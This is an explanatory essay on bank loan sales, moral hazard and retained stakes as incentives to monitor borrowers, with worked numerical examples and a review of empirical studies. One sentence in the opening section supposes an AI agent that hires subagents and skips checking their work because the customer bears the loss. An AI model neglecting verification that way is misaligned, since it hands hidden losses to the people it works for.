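# Loan Sales, Moral Hazard and the Incentive to Monitor, for Banks and for AI Agents That Subcontract

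## What a loan sale is and why it seemed impossible

A loan sale is a contract under which the lender that made a loan, called the originator, passes some or all of the loan's payments to a buyer in return for cash today. If the borrower fails to pay, the buyer normally takes the loss and has no claim on the originator. Banks in the United States had sold loans to one another for decades, but they began to sell business loans in large amounts only in the 1980s. Banking economists had trouble explaining how they could.

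Loan sales seemed impossible because part of a bank's work on a loan comes after it has paid out the money. The bank monitors the borrower, which makes repayment more likely. Once it has sold the loan, the bank still bears the cost of monitoring, but the buyer gets the benefit. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, raise a similar problem. An agent that hires other agents for part of a job may have little reason to check their work if the customer bears the loss when the work is bad.

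### What a bank does after it lends

Economists call this work monitoring, which means costly effort a bank makes after lending to raise the chance of repayment. Liberty Street Economics (2022), the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists examples such as reading a firm's financial reports, visiting its sites, talking with its managers and asking outsiders for valuations. On syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, banks typically demand information from the borrower at least once a month, and about a fifth of the loans involve site visits or outside appraisals, according to *Bank monitoring*. Screening is the check a bank makes before it lends. For example, a bank screens a bakery by reading its old accounts to decide whether to lend, and monitors it by going through its accounts every quarter after lending.

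Monitoring is easy to see in construction loans. The bank pays out the money in instalments as the builder completes each stage, and it may send an inspector before releasing the next one. Heitz, Martin and Ufier (2022), in *Bank Monitoring with On-Site Inspections*, studied nearly 30,000 such loans from one large bank. They found that the bank refused more payment requests when the inspector's report was negative, and that inspections reduced default. Because banks inspect their riskiest loans most, they estimated the effect on default by comparing loans by the number of instalments in the original schedule, since each instalment gives the bank an occasion to inspect. A longer schedule might itself prevent some defaults by releasing the money more slowly, so this method may not fully isolate the effect of inspections. The study is still some of the most direct evidence that monitoring changes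 what happens to a loan.

Savers leave this work to banks because it would cost too much for each of them to do it. The standard account is a 1984 model of delegated monitoring, which *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond 1996) illustrates with an example. A firm needs to borrow $1 million from 10,000 savers with $100 each, and monitoring the firm costs $200. If every saver did it, the total would be $2 million, twice the loan, so nobody does. But savers who cannot see the firm's takings can make it pay only by threatening to close it whenever it pays less than it owes. One time in five, the firm really has too little to pay in full, and closing it then destroys $1 million of value. The expected loss is $200,000, which $200 of monitoring would avoid. The savers therefore do better to deposit their money in a bank and let the bank monitor the firm. Nobody then needs to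 monitor the bank, because it owes its depositors a fixed sum, fails if it cannot pay, and keeps whatever it collects beyond that. If it monitors its loans and lends to many firms whose troubles do not coincide, it will seldom fail. Even a bank with just two loans lowers the firm's interest rate from 31.25 percent to 18.875 percent in the example.

The banker in this story monitors because the banker keeps what is left after paying the depositors. The banker has this incentive only if the bank holds on to the loans.

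### The participation contract

The usual loan sale of the 1980s took the form of a participation. As Haubrich and Thomson (1993), in *The Evolving Loan Sales Market*, describe it, the original agreement between bank and borrower stays in force, and the bank goes on collecting payments, overseeing the collateral and examining the books. The buyer receives a share of whatever the borrower pays. Often the borrower never learns of the sale. The buyer has no legal relationship with the borrower, and so cannot act directly if the borrower breaks the terms of the loan. (Two rarer contracts give the buyer more: an assignment carries some rights against the borrower, and a novation puts the buyer in the bank's place altogether.)

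The bank earns a spread for its continuing work, equal to the gap between the rate the borrower pays and the rate the bank passes on to the buyer. James (1987), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, cited a survey that found an average spread of 15 basis points, or 0.15 percent a year, which is $15,000 a year on a $10 million loan. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses this income and the buyer may lose millions, so the spread by itself gives the bank little reason to do its continuing work carefully.

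The obvious remedy would have been for the bank to promise to cover the buyer's losses. With this promise, known as recourse, the bank would have as much to lose as before the sale. But a bank must fund part of its lending with capital, meaning its shareholders' money, and regulators counted a loan sold with recourse as though the bank still held it. In 1983 the body that sets US accounting standards had allowed a transfer with recourse to count as a sale if the seller could reasonably estimate what the promise would cost. The bank regulators refused to follow. Their explanation, which is in the archive of the FDIC (the federal insurer of bank deposits), is based on who bears the risk. If a bank sells a package of good loans with an expected loss of 1 percent and agrees to cover losses of up to 10 percent, it has in practice kept all the risk. The regulators treated such a deal as a borrowing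 by the bank, for the full amount. To get a loan off its balance sheet, a bank therefore had to sell it without the promise that would have reassured the buyer most.

### The puzzle

This contract looks unworkable under Diamond's argument, because the bank no longer gains from monitoring and buyers cannot see whether it monitors. They would assume it does not and pay only what an unmonitored loan is worth. Gorton and Pennacchi (1990), in *Banks and Loan Sales*, concluded that under existing theories banks should be unable to sell the loans they make. Yet outstanding sales of commercial loans by US banks rose from $26.7 billion in the second quarter of 1983 to $290.9 billion in the third quarter of 1989, although the contract had not changed for at least fifty years.

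Buyers face two dangers. Moral hazard arises when a party makes too little effort because nobody can see its effort and others bear the loss. A bank that has lent to a sound bakery, for example, might sell the loan and then stop reading the bakery's accounts. Adverse selection arises when a seller who knows more than the buyer sells the worse assets. A bank with loans to two bakeries might hear that one has lost its biggest customer and sell that bakery's loan. Inspecting the bank's files on the day of the sale would protect a buyer from adverse selection, but not from moral hazard, because the bank could still stop monitoring afterwards. There is a little early evidence on adverse selection. *Loan Sales, Implicit Contracts, and Bank Structure* (Haubrich and Thomson, 1993) found no significant link between a bank's loan losses and the amount it sold. This test is weak because it uses losses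 on the bank's own books and does not follow the loans it sold.

Banks did sell loans that needed monitoring, though few of the early ones did. In 1985, 80 percent of sales had maturities of 90 days or less. But by the middle of 1987 more than half of all sales in the market ran for over a year, and by the end of the decade fewer than half of the loans sold were to firms with an investment-grade rating. Gorton and Pennacchi's data cover 872 sales by one large bank in 1987 and 1988. These loans had an average life of about 28 days, which left little time for monitoring, but 538 of the borrowers had no rating for commercial paper (the short-term debt that large firms sell straight to investors), so buyers had to rely on the bank's judgement. Gorton and Pennacchi also argue that a buyer who wanted nothing from the bank would do better to lend to the firm directly, because a direct lender has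 rights against the firm if it fails and the buyer of a participation has none.

The market later shrank to about $120 billion at the end of 1992, but that was still far more than the theory allowed for. Haubrich and Thomson found that neither the recession of 1990–91 nor the end of the merger boom could explain the whole fall.

### Why banks wanted to sell

Banks sold loans partly because of regulation. A large bank had to hold about $6 of capital for every $100 of assets, and capital is more expensive than deposits, partly because a bank can deduct interest from its taxable profit but not payments to shareholders. The bank also had to keep some of its deposits at the Federal Reserve, where they earned no interest. Once it sold a loan, it no longer needed capital or reserves for that loan. Selling also raises cash for a bank with more good borrowers than its deposits can fund, and lets a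 bank whose customers all depend on one local industry spread its risk.

It is less clear how much each motive mattered. Pavel and Phillis, in *Why commercial banks sell loans*, compared 13,763 US banks, of which 8,190 sold loans in 1985. They found that the regulatory burdens had an important effect, but that a bank's diversification and its advantage in making and servicing loans mattered more. Haubrich and Thomson found that banks with less capital sold more loans, though a simpler statistical method gave the opposite result. James doubted that regulation fully explained loan sales, since the lending arm of General Motors, which did not face the same rules, sold over $7 billion of loans in 1986. In addition, many of the buyers were banks under the same reserve requirements as the sellers.

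For the question of monitoring, the bank's motives for selling can be treated together. In *Monitoring in Originate-to-Distribute Lending*, Winton and Yerramilli represent the need for cash and the cost of capital with a single number, β (beta), the extra value of cash now. A dollar from a sale today is worth 1 + β to the bank, and a dollar that it waits to collect from the borrower is worth 1. Diversification fits β a little less exactly because it concerns risk rather than timing, but it also makes the bank prefer a buyer's money to the borrower's promise. If β were zero, the bank could keep every loan at no cost, and there would be no loan sales to explain.

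An example shows how β and monitoring conflict. A bank lends $100. If the borrower succeeds, it repays R = $110; if it fails, the bank recovers C = $50. Monitoring costs the bank m = $2 and raises the chance of success by Δ = 0.10, from p = 0.85 to 0.95. A bank that keeps the loan gains Δ(R − C) = 0.10 × $60 = $6 by monitoring, so it spends the $2. The loan is then worth 0.95 × $110 + 0.05 × $50 = $107, or $105 after the cost of monitoring. If the bank sells the whole loan, the $6 would go to the buyer, so the bank doesn't monitor and saves the $2. Buyers who foresee this pay 0.85 × $110 + 0.15 × $50 = $101.

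With β at 0.02, the sale is worth $101 × 1.02 = $103.02 to the bank, less than the $105 from keeping the loan, so the bank doesn't sell. With β at 0.05, the sale is worth $106.05, so the bank sells and nobody monitors. If buyers were sure the bank would monitor, they would pay $107, and the bank would end up with $107 × 1.05 − $2 = $110.35. A believable commitment to monitor is therefore worth $110.35 − $106.05 = $4.30 to this bank.

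So a strong enough need for cash could explain loan sales by itself, but the bank would then neglect the loans it sold. Buyers who expected the bank to stop monitoring, and who thought it mattered, should have demanded a yield above the borrower's rate. In Gorton and Pennacchi's sample, buyers accepted a yield about 12 basis points below it. Either neglect would have done little harm to these very short loans, or something had persuaded the buyers that the bank would keep monitoring.

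### What could keep a seller monitoring

Economists have proposed four candidates for that something. The most direct is a retained share. The bank sells only part of the loan and keeps a fraction α (alpha), so it still loses money when the borrower defaults. Gorton and Pennacchi, extending an earlier model of Pennacchi's, looked for evidence of retained shares in the loan sales of the bank they studied. No participation contract required the bank to keep a share, so if keeping one was part of the deal, the market had to enforce it.

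Another candidate is reputation, meaning buyers' expectation that a bank will monitor, based on how its past loans turned out. James noted that most of the loans were short-term and that the same banks kept returning to the market, so a bank that failed to monitor its borrowers could expect this to hurt its later sales. In *Loan Sales, Recourse, and Reputation*, Gorton and Haubrich asked how far reputation could replace a stake in the loan.

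A bank might also support the buyers of failing loans even when no contract requires it, for instance by buying the loans back. This is called implicit recourse, and it is an unwritten version of the forbidden guarantee. Banks did sometimes buy back loans they had sold.

Finally, buyers might be able to check the monitoring themselves. More than three-quarters of the buyers were other banks, which know what proper monitoring looks like, and cheaper computing and telecommunications had cut the cost of passing information between banks. If a buyer can observe whether the selling bank monitors, the two can write monitoring into their agreement, and the selling bank doesn't need to keep any of the loan.

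## How keeping a share of the loan preserves the reason to monitor

The share of a loan that a bank must keep to have a reason to monitor depends on what monitoring costs and how much it raises the expected repayment.

### The incentive constraint

Suppose a bank has made a loan, sold the fraction 1 − α and kept the share α. The buyers have already paid, so the price can't affect what the bank does next. The bank's own share will bring in αR if the borrower's project succeeds and αC if it fails. Without monitoring, the project succeeds with probability p, and the bank expects its share to bring in

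α[pR + (1 − p)C].

With monitoring, the chance of success rises by Δ and the bank pays the cost m, so it expects

α[(p + Δ)R + (1 − p − Δ)C] − m.

Subtracting the amount without monitoring from the amount with it leaves αΔ(R − C) − m. The bank therefore does at least as well by monitoring if

αΔ(R − C) ≥ m.

In Winton and Yerramilli's model, the incentive constraint is the condition under which a bank monitors even if it has no reputation to protect. Monitoring costs m and adds Δ(R − C) to the expected value of the whole loan. The bank pays all of the cost but gets only a fraction α of the benefit, where α is the share of the loan it keeps, so α must be at least m/[Δ(R − C)].

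The share the bank must keep doesn't depend on p, the chance of success without monitoring. A risky loan requires a larger share only if monitoring it costs more or achieves less. Better collateral also raises the required share. If the bank can recover more in a default, C is higher and a default costs the bank less, so it has less reason to prevent one and must keep a larger share to have enough reason to monitor.

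Another $100 loan has R = $110 and C = $50, as before, but its chance of success is p = 0.90 without monitoring, and monitoring raises it by Δ = 0.05 at a cost of m = $0.90. Monitoring then adds 0.05 × $60 = $3.00 to the expected repayment, so the bank must keep at least 0.90/3.00 = 30 percent of the loan for monitoring to cover its cost. If the bank keeps 20 percent, it gains only $0.60 from monitoring, so it doesn't monitor. If the collateral were worth $80 in a default, monitoring would add only $1.50, and the bank would have to keep at least 60 percent.

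The example treats R as fixed. In Winton and Yerramilli's model, the bank agrees the interest rate with the borrower before deciding how much of the loan to keep, and the borrower accepts only if it expects a certain minimum profit. A borrower who expects no monitoring also expects to succeed less often, so R must be lower to leave it more profit when it succeeds. This narrows the gap between R and C, so the bank must keep a larger share to have a reason to monitor. The difference can be small. If the project pays $120 and the borrower wants an expected profit of $9.50, R is $110 with monitoring and $109.44 without it, and the share needed rises from 30 percent to 30.3 percent.

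### Why the seller pays for its own neglect

Buyers who can see how much of the loan the bank keeps can use the incentive constraint to work out whether it will monitor, and they pay accordingly. In the example, the whole loan is worth 0.95 × $110 + 0.05 × $50 = $107 if the bank monitors and 0.90 × $110 + 0.10 × $50 = $104 if it does not. A bank that sells the whole loan gets only $104, so the buyers lose nothing when it doesn't monitor. The bank saves $0.90 on monitoring but gives up $3.00 in price, so it would be better off if it could commit to monitoring.

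Keeping a share of the loan preserves the reason to monitor, but it is expensive for a bank that needs cash. When β, the extra value of cash now, is 0.05, the bank's position depends on the share it keeps as follows.

| Share kept | Does the bank monitor? | Buyers pay | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | $104.00 | $109.20 |
| 20% | No | $83.20 | $108.16 |
| 30% | Yes | $74.90 | $109.85 |
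| 40% | Yes | $64.20 | $109.31 |
| 100% | Yes | nothing | $106.10 |

The bank does best by keeping exactly 30 percent of the loan. It sells 70 percent for $74.90, which is worth $78.65 to it, holds a share worth $32.10 and spends $0.90 on monitoring. Keeping 20 percent is worse than keeping nothing, because the bank ties up money in the loan without persuading anyone that it will monitor. Keeping more than 30 percent ties up more money for no further gain.

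At β = 0.10 the order reverses. Keeping 30 percent and monitoring is worth $113.59, and selling everything is worth $114.40. The two options are equal when 107(1 + 0.7β) − 0.90 = 104(1 + β), or at a β of about 0.072. Above that, the bank needs cash enough to accept a lower price, so it sells the whole loan without deceiving anyone. Nobody then monitors the loan, even though monitoring would cost $0.90 and add $3.00 to the repayment.

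The argument assumes that buyers can foresee whether the bank will monitor. If they wrongly believed that a bank with no share would monitor, they would pay $107 for a loan worth $104 and lose the $3 themselves. Winton and Yerramilli assume fully rational investors, but they concede that many participants in the boom before the 2008 financial crisis seem to have been more credulous, and that a model like theirs can't completely explain that episode.

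### Pennacchi's model of why banks sell

Pennacchi's *Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital* (1988) models how much of its lending a bank can sell when buyers worry about monitoring. In the model, capital and reserve requirements raise the cost of a bank's own funding. A bank that must also compete for deposits can't profit from holding assets that anyone could buy, so its profit has to come from services such as monitoring. The bank can fund loans more cheaply by selling them, but moral hazard limits how much it can sell.

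The figures that Gorton and Pennacchi later used for a large bank show where the extra cost comes from. The bank raises $6 of every $100 from shareholders and $94 from depositors. It must keep 3 percent of the deposits idle as reserves, so it can lend only $97.18. It pays depositors about LIBOR, the rate at which large banks lend to one another, which averaged 7.29 percent in their data. Because payments to shareholders come out of profits taxed at 34 percent, the bank must earn about $1.52 to pay them $1. Even if shareholders ask for no more than LIBOR, the bank's funds cost it about 7.7 percent. If they ask for 7 percentage points more, roughly the historical premium on US shares, the cost is about 8.4 percent. Selling the loan to a buyer who accepts LIBOR therefore saves the bank between 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points a year. β is this saving over the life of the loan.

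*Loan Sales and the Cost of Bank Capital* also explains why some banks buy loans. In Haubrich and Thomson's simplified version, a bank with plenty of cheap local deposits and few good borrowers buys loans, and a bank in the opposite position sells them. They compared this with the quarterly reports of US banks from 1984 to 1992, about 477,000 observations, 294,000 of them with no loan sales. Banks sold more if they relied more on money-market funding, had more loans on their books and earned higher interest margins. The model predicts this for banks with more good borrowers than cheap deposits. But their equation couldn't explain the market's rise and fall over the period. It also used each bank's total sales relative to its assets, so it doesn't show what share of individual loans banks kept. Their version of the model assumes that the bank keeps enough to go on monitoring.

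### When the bank chooses how much to monitor

In the $100 example the bank either monitors or does not. A real bank can read a borrower's accounts every month or once a year, and selling more of a loan may lead it to monitor less without stopping. Gorton and Pennacchi allowed for this when they extended Pennacchi's model in a paper circulated in 1990 and published in 1995. Their bank chooses how much to spend on monitoring and what fraction of the loan to sell. It can also give an unwritten guarantee on the part it sells, which would leave it exposed to default much as a retained share would. Regulation allowed the bank to sell only the same fraction of every payment, so it could not, for instance, keep the part of the loan that takes the first losses.

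The bank spends on monitoring until one more dollar would save it only one dollar on its own share. If it keeps half the loan, it stops when one more dollar would save two dollars on the whole loan, because it gets only half of the saving. Gorton and Pennacchi assume that each extra dollar of monitoring removes the same proportion of the remaining expected loss. The expected loss left after monitoring is then inversely proportional to the bank's share. A bank that keeps half the loan leaves twice as much expected loss as one that keeps all of it, and a bank that keeps a quarter leaves four times as much.

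Buyers see this coming and pay less, so each extra slice the bank sells lowers the price of all the others. The bank sells until this cost equals the advantage of cheaper funding. If ℓ is the expected loss per dollar of promised repayment, after taking account of the bank's weaker monitoring, the best fraction to sell is

1 − α = β(1 − ℓ)/(β + ℓ).

When the expected loss is small, this is close to β/(β + ℓ), so the fraction sold depends on the size of the funding advantage relative to the loss that buyers expect. Since buyers require a higher yield on a loan with a higher expected loss, the formula also links the fraction sold to the gap between the buyers' yield and LIBOR, which economists can observe.

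Two examples show why the bank sells less of a loan that needs more monitoring. Each loan promises $100, β is 0.05, and the expected loss without monitoring is $15. The first loan needs less monitoring. If the bank kept all of it, it would spend $1.93 on monitoring and reduce the expected loss to $0.60. Under the formula, the bank sells 70 percent of this loan, so it spends only $1.21 on monitoring and the expected loss rises to $2.00. If the bank kept all of the second loan, it would spend $5.29 on monitoring and the expected loss would still be $4.00. Selling 70 percent would raise the expected loss to $13.33 and lower the price so much that the sale wouldn't be worth it. The bank therefore sells 40 percent and spends $3.24 on monitoring, which leaves an expected loss of $6.67.

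If buyers can observe the monitoring, the bank has no reason to keep a costly share, because the contract can require as much monitoring as the bank would do if it owned the whole loan. In the earlier example with β at 0.05, a bank that sold the whole loan under such a contract would end up with $107 × 1.05 − $0.90 = $111.45, which is $1.60 more than it gets by keeping 30 percent when its monitoring is hidden.

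### The test on 872 loan sales

Gorton and Pennacchi tested the model on 872 loan sales that one large bank made in 1987 and 1988. The bank sold the whole loan in 512 of these sales and kept a share in the other 360. Across all the sales, it sold an average of 76 percent of the loan, so when it kept a share, it must have sold about 42 percent on average.

In a simple regression, the share the bank kept rose by 0.15 percentage points for each extra day of maturity (standard error 0.05), or about 4.5 points for each extra month. This fits the theory, because a longer loan leaves more time for monitoring to matter. The pattern was strongest for borrowers with the second-best credit rating, A1. The bank sold 87 percent of their loans on average when the maturity was 6 to 15 days and 46 percent when it was 31 to 60 days. For unrated borrowers, the share sold fell only from 78 to 70 percent. Once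 maturity was taken into account, a weaker rating had no clear effect on the share kept (0.7 points for each step down the scale, standard error 0.8). Maturity and rating together explained barely 1 percent of the variation in the share kept.

In another regression, buyers accepted a lower yield when the bank sold a larger fraction of the loan, which seems to contradict the theory. The yield was about 2.5 basis points lower when the bank sold the whole loan rather than half, although buyers of a whole loan should have expected less monitoring. Gorton and Pennacchi suggest that the causation runs the other way, with the bank choosing to sell larger shares of the loans that needed little monitoring, as their model implies. They needed a model because a plain comparison of shares and yields mixes the bank's choice of what to sell with the buyers' response.

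The main test compares the fraction of each loan that the bank sold with the fraction given by the formula. The coefficient linking the two (both in logarithms) should be 1 if the bank behaved as the formula implies and 0 if the formula is irrelevant. The statistical method accounts for the fact that a bank can't sell more than the whole loan. The table gives the central estimates and those for guarantees and observability.

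| What the test estimates | Sales used | Value in theory | Estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between formula and fraction sold, if bank equity costs no more than LIBOR | 872 | 1 | 0.60 (0.34) |
| The same, if bank equity costs 7 points more | 872 | 1 | 1.30 (0.78) |
| Fraction of the sold part under an implicit guarantee, the same for all loans | 872 | 0 to 1 | 0.51 (127) |
| Link between formula and fraction sold, with guarantees that vary by loan | 360 | 1 | 0.003 (0.025) |
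| Effect of hidden monitoring | 334 | 1 if hidden, 0 if observable | −0.66 (10.1) |

The estimates in the first two rows are both compatible with 1, and both differ from 0 at the 10 percent significance level, though not at the usual 5 percent. Gorton and Pennacchi call this weak evidence that the retained share helps keep the bank monitoring, which seems fair. The formula also does well on a loan with average yields, where buyers earned about 12 basis points more than LIBOR. With the lower cost of equity, it predicts that the bank will sell 79 percent of the loan, close to the actual mean of 76 percent. With the higher cost of equity, it predicts 90 percent.

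But the formula fits the individual sales less well. It implies that the bank should keep at least a small share of every loan that yields buyers more than LIBOR, but the bank sold most of its loans whole. When Gorton and Pennacchi ruled out guarantees, they estimated a constant of 0.83 (standard error 0.11) where the theory has zero, so the bank tended to sell more than the formula implies. The estimate for the 360 partial sales is worse for the theory. Gorton and Pennacchi used that test to look for guarantees and remarked only that none of its coefficients differed significantly from zero. But the coefficient on the formula was almost exactly zero, and its standard error was small enough to rule out 1, the value the theory implies. Among the loans in which the bank kept a share, the size of the share had no visible connection with the formula. The equation was difficult to estimate and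 its other results make little sense, so this doesn't refute the theory, but it weakens the support from the full sample.

### Guarantees and observability

If the bank was quietly guaranteeing the loans it sold, it could have sold an entire loan and still had a reason to monitor the borrower. Gorton and Pennacchi looked for such guarantees in three ways and found none. One test relied on the fact that a guarantee is worth less if the guarantor may fail, so buyers who counted on one should have demanded a higher yield when the bank looked weaker. The bank's chance of failing before the loan matured, inferred from its share price, had no detectable effect on the yield (a coefficient of 0.007, with a standard error of 0.051).

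They then added guarantees to the full model. When they assumed that the bank guaranteed the same fraction of every sale, their estimates of that fraction ranged from 0.51 to 0.81, with standard errors from 73 to 341. The fraction must lie between 0 and 1, so these estimates are uninformative. When they let the guarantee vary from loan to loan, the estimates implied an average guarantee of −5.3 or −0.35, depending on the assumed cost of equity, and a negative guarantee has no meaning here.

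The standard errors are probably huge because this bank was almost certain to survive until each loan matured. Its estimated chance of failing before then averaged about 1 in 21,000. A uniform guarantee would therefore have affected every sale in nearly the same way, making its effect statistically indistinguishable from that of anything else all the sales had in common. So the null result isn't good evidence that there was no guarantee. An earlier study by Gorton and Pennacchi, which used yields averaged over several banks, had found very weak signs of guarantees.

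The remaining possibility was that buyers could see whether the bank was monitoring. If they can't, they should expect larger losses when the bank keeps a smaller share, and demand a higher yield than on otherwise similar loans. The bank's share should make no difference to the yield if they can. The test needs a measure of how much each loan gains from monitoring. Gorton and Pennacchi used the borrower's commercial paper rating, which limited them to the 334 sales of loans whose borrowers had one.

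The coefficient for hidden monitoring should have been 1 if monitoring was hidden and 0 if buyers could observe it. The estimate was −0.66 with a standard error of 10.1, which is compatible with both. A second coefficient should have been 1 in either case but was estimated at 0.37 with a standard error of 0.06, so something in the equation was wrong. Gorton and Pennacchi nevertheless concluded that buyers may now be able to observe a bank's monitoring, although the test didn't favor that conclusion over the opposite one.

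They also had some indirect evidence. New issues of high-yield "junk" bonds, which only a well-informed investor can value, grew from less than $1.5 billion a year before 1981 to over $30 billion in 1986. At the end of 1988, institutions such as insurers and mutual funds held three-quarters of these bonds. This suggests that large investors had become better at judging risky companies. Checking whether a bank is monitoring its borrowers is a different skill, though other banks might well have it.

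### What one bank's short loans can show

The sample is good evidence that a large bank could sell loans without keeping a share, since one did so 512 times in twenty months. It is much weaker evidence about why buyers accepted this. In any given sale, the loan may have needed no monitoring, the buyer may have paid less because it expected the bank to neglect monitoring, or something other than a retained share may have kept the bank monitoring.

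The loans sold also had unusually short maturities. None ran for more than a year, while Gorton and Pennacchi put the market average at the time at about a year. They think this is because the bank sold no merger loans, which often ran for around five years. Buyers of such short loans took little risk. Unrated loans with 16 to 30 days to run yielded about 16 basis points a year over LIBOR. On the average sale of $13.4 million, over the sample's average loan life of 28 days, that comes to roughly $1,600. If the extra yield paid for expected losses, as the model assumes, buyers expected to lose about that much to default. Their willingness to take that risk is weak evidence of what they would accept on a five-year loan to a heavily indebted company.

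Gorton and Pennacchi study only one seller, so they can't compare a bank that was short of capital with one that had plenty, or a trusted bank with an unknown one. They also don't measure monitoring directly. They infer the bank's effort from yields and shares, so they can't check whether it worked harder on the loans in which it kept more. A bank might also keep a share because it couldn't find enough buyers, which would look the same in the data.

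Even when a bank deliberately keeps a share of a loan, it may do so for reasons other than monitoring. *The Dynamics of Loan Sales and Lender Incentives* (Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec, 2024) models a lender that has to screen the borrower before lending and monitor it afterwards. In the model, the lender should start with a larger share of a short loan than of a long one, because it is exposed to its own screening mistakes for less time and so needs more at stake to screen carefully. The bank in the 1987–88 sample did the opposite and kept a smaller share of its shorter loans, though all its loans were short by the standards of corporate lending. Gryglewicz and colleagues also warn that a lender's initial share is a poor measure of its later monitoring, because the lender may sell more of the loan. They recommend using the share it holds at the time of monitoring, and cite a 2021 study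 of syndicated loans by Gustafson, Ivanov and Meisenzahl, which found that lenders with a larger share monitored more.

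## Which part of the loan to keep, and for how long

The bank that Gorton and Pennacchi studied could keep only an equal slice of a loan, meaning the same fraction of every payment. A bank that sells many loans together can instead pool them and divide the payments into pieces, called tranches, that bear losses in a fixed order. The first-loss piece, or equity tranche, absorbs losses until nothing is left of it. A middle piece, or mezzanine tranche, absorbs the next losses, and the senior piece loses money only when the other two have run out. The bank's incentive to monitor depends heavily on which piece it keeps.

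### One pool, three stakes

Suppose a bank has a pool of twenty of the $100 loans from the earlier example. Each pays $110 if the borrower succeeds and $50 if it fails, so the pool pays $2,200 if every borrower succeeds and $60 less for each failure. Monitoring costs $0.90 a loan, or $18 in all. The number of failures depends on the economy as well as on whether the bank monitors. In a good year, which has a 75 percent chance, no loan fails if the bank monitors and one fails if it doesn't. In a bad year, four fail with monitoring and five without. On average, one loan in twenty fails with monitoring and two without, as in the earlier example.

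Monitoring saves the pool $60 in either kind of year. The table shows how much of that $60 goes to a bank that keeps a stake promising $240. The first-loss piece bears the first $240 of losses and the middle piece bears the next $240. The money tied up is the stake's expected value if the bank monitors, which is what buyers would have paid for it.

| Stake kept | Good year, with / without monitoring | Bad year, with / without monitoring | Money tied up | Gain from monitoring | Gain per $100 tied up |
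|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slice (10.9%) | $240 / $233 | $214 / $207 | $233 | $6.55 | $2.80 |
| First-loss piece | $240 / $180 | $0 / $0 | $180 | $45 | $25 |
| Middle piece | $240 / $240 | $240 / $180 | $240 | $15 | $6.25 |

Only the first-loss piece brings the bank more than the $18 that monitoring costs. An equal slice would have to be 30 percent of the pool, which ties up $642 instead of $180. With β at 0.05, the bank is $23.10 better off with the first-loss piece. (An even thinner first-loss piece would do here, but only because a monitored loan never fails in a good year. Real pools are less tidy.)

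The equal slice does badly because most of its value comes from money that the pool pays whether or not the bank monitors, which is at least $1,900 even in a bad year. A bank that keeps an equal slice ties up cash in its share of that $1,900 without adding to its incentive to monitor. If the bank keeps the first-loss piece instead, the $1,900 goes to the buyers.

Robert Innes proved a general result of this kind in 1990, which *Incentives and tranche retention in securitisation* (Fender and Mitchell, 2009) summarises. An entrepreneur with limited liability, who can't lose more than the business is worth, makes a hidden effort that raises profit. If the outside investor's payment may never fall when profit rises, the best contract is ordinary debt, in which the investor gets a fixed sum and the entrepreneur gets whatever is left. A bank that keeps the first-loss piece is in the entrepreneur's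 position, and the buyers of the other pieces hold something like debt.

Innes's result requires that better outcomes always be stronger evidence of effort. The pool above violates this condition, because a $240 loss means the bank monitored the pool in a bad year, while a $60 loss means it neglected the pool in a good one. So a contract that pays more for smaller losses will sometimes reward luck rather than effort.

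### When a downturn empties the first-loss piece

In a bad year the first-loss piece pays nothing even if the bank has monitored, because four failures use up the $240. The bank's incentive therefore depends on how likely it thinks a bad year is. If it puts the chance at q, the expected gain from monitoring is $60 × (1 − q) for a bank holding the first-loss piece and $60 × q for a bank holding the middle piece. The gain covers the cost of monitoring if q is at most 70 percent for the first-loss piece, or at least 30 percent for the middle piece. At 80 percent, the gains are $12 and $48, so a bank with the first-loss piece stops monitoring and a bank with the middle piece continues.

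Fender and Mitchell found the same reversal in a model of screening. Their bank lends to a mixture of good and bad borrowers, and more screening raises the proportion of good ones. In a downturn, all the bad borrowers and some of the good ones default. When a downturn is unlikely, the bank screens most if it keeps the first-loss piece. When a downturn is likely and would exhaust that piece, keeping a middle piece of the same size can lead to more screening. So can keeping an equal slice, since it never runs out, but the slice would generally have to be thick to beat both of the others.

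The problem should be worse for monitoring than for screening. A bank screens before anyone knows what the economy will do, but it keeps monitoring afterwards. Once it sees that a downturn has wiped out its first-loss piece, q is in effect 1, and the bank has nothing left to protect by monitoring.

One remedy is for the bank to keep a thicker piece. If it takes the first $300 of losses, it still has $60 left in a bad year when it monitors and nothing when it doesn't. It then gains the full $60 from monitoring in either kind of year, as though it owned the whole pool, and at the original odds it ties up only $240. But the piece has to be sized for the downturn that actually comes, because six or seven failures would wipe it out too.

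The form of the stake matters for regulation. After the 2008 crisis, the European Union required originators to keep at least 5 percent of what they securitise, and let them choose between an equal slice, a first-loss piece and some other forms. In the example, a 5 percent slice and a first-loss piece of the same face value, $110, would both satisfy the rule, but the bank would gain $3 from monitoring with the slice and $45 with the first-loss piece.

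Regulators also cannot count on a bank to choose the stake that makes it screen borrowers most carefully. *A Shot at Regulating Securitization* (Kiff and Kisser, 2011) extends Fender and Mitchell's model by letting the bank choose the size of its stake to maximise profit. Screening was highest when the bank kept the first-loss piece, but the bank usually made more money by keeping the middle piece, which required less capital and less screening. The difference in profit was larger when the economic outlook was good. Part of the difference comes from assuming that a bank can book the safer pieces it sells at more than their face value, using a formula that Kiff and Kisser admit is somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that forcing every bank to keep the first-loss piece might shut down some securitisation markets.

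### Protecting the bank from bad luck

The evidence so far suggests that a bank monitors more when it bears more of the risk. In *Optimal credit risk transfer, monitored finance, and banks*, Chiesa (2008) argues that the effect depends on which risk the bank bears. In her model, monitoring matters only in a downturn, when it reduces the number of failures without preventing them all. In an upturn, every borrower succeeds with or without monitoring.

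One change to the same pool illustrates this. Suppose that no loans fail in a good year, with or without monitoring, and that in a bad year four fail with monitoring and eight without. The averages are as before, so monitoring still saves $60 on average. But the $240 first-loss piece now gives the bank no reason to monitor, because it pays in full in a good year and nothing in a bad one, whether or not the bank monitors.

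In Chiesa's solution, the bank sells the whole pool and gives the buyers the right to sell it back at a fixed price. Suppose that price is $1,960, which is what the pool pays in a bad year if the bank has monitored. As long as the bank monitors, the buyers never use the right, because the pool always pays at least that much. If the bank has neglected the loans and a bad year comes, the pool pays only $1,720, the buyers return it, and the bank loses $240. Neglect then costs the bank $60 on average, against the $18 it saves. The buyers still bear the losses that the economy causes, but not the extra losses from the bank's neglect. In this pool, the bank's exposure is the same as if it had kept the middle piece.

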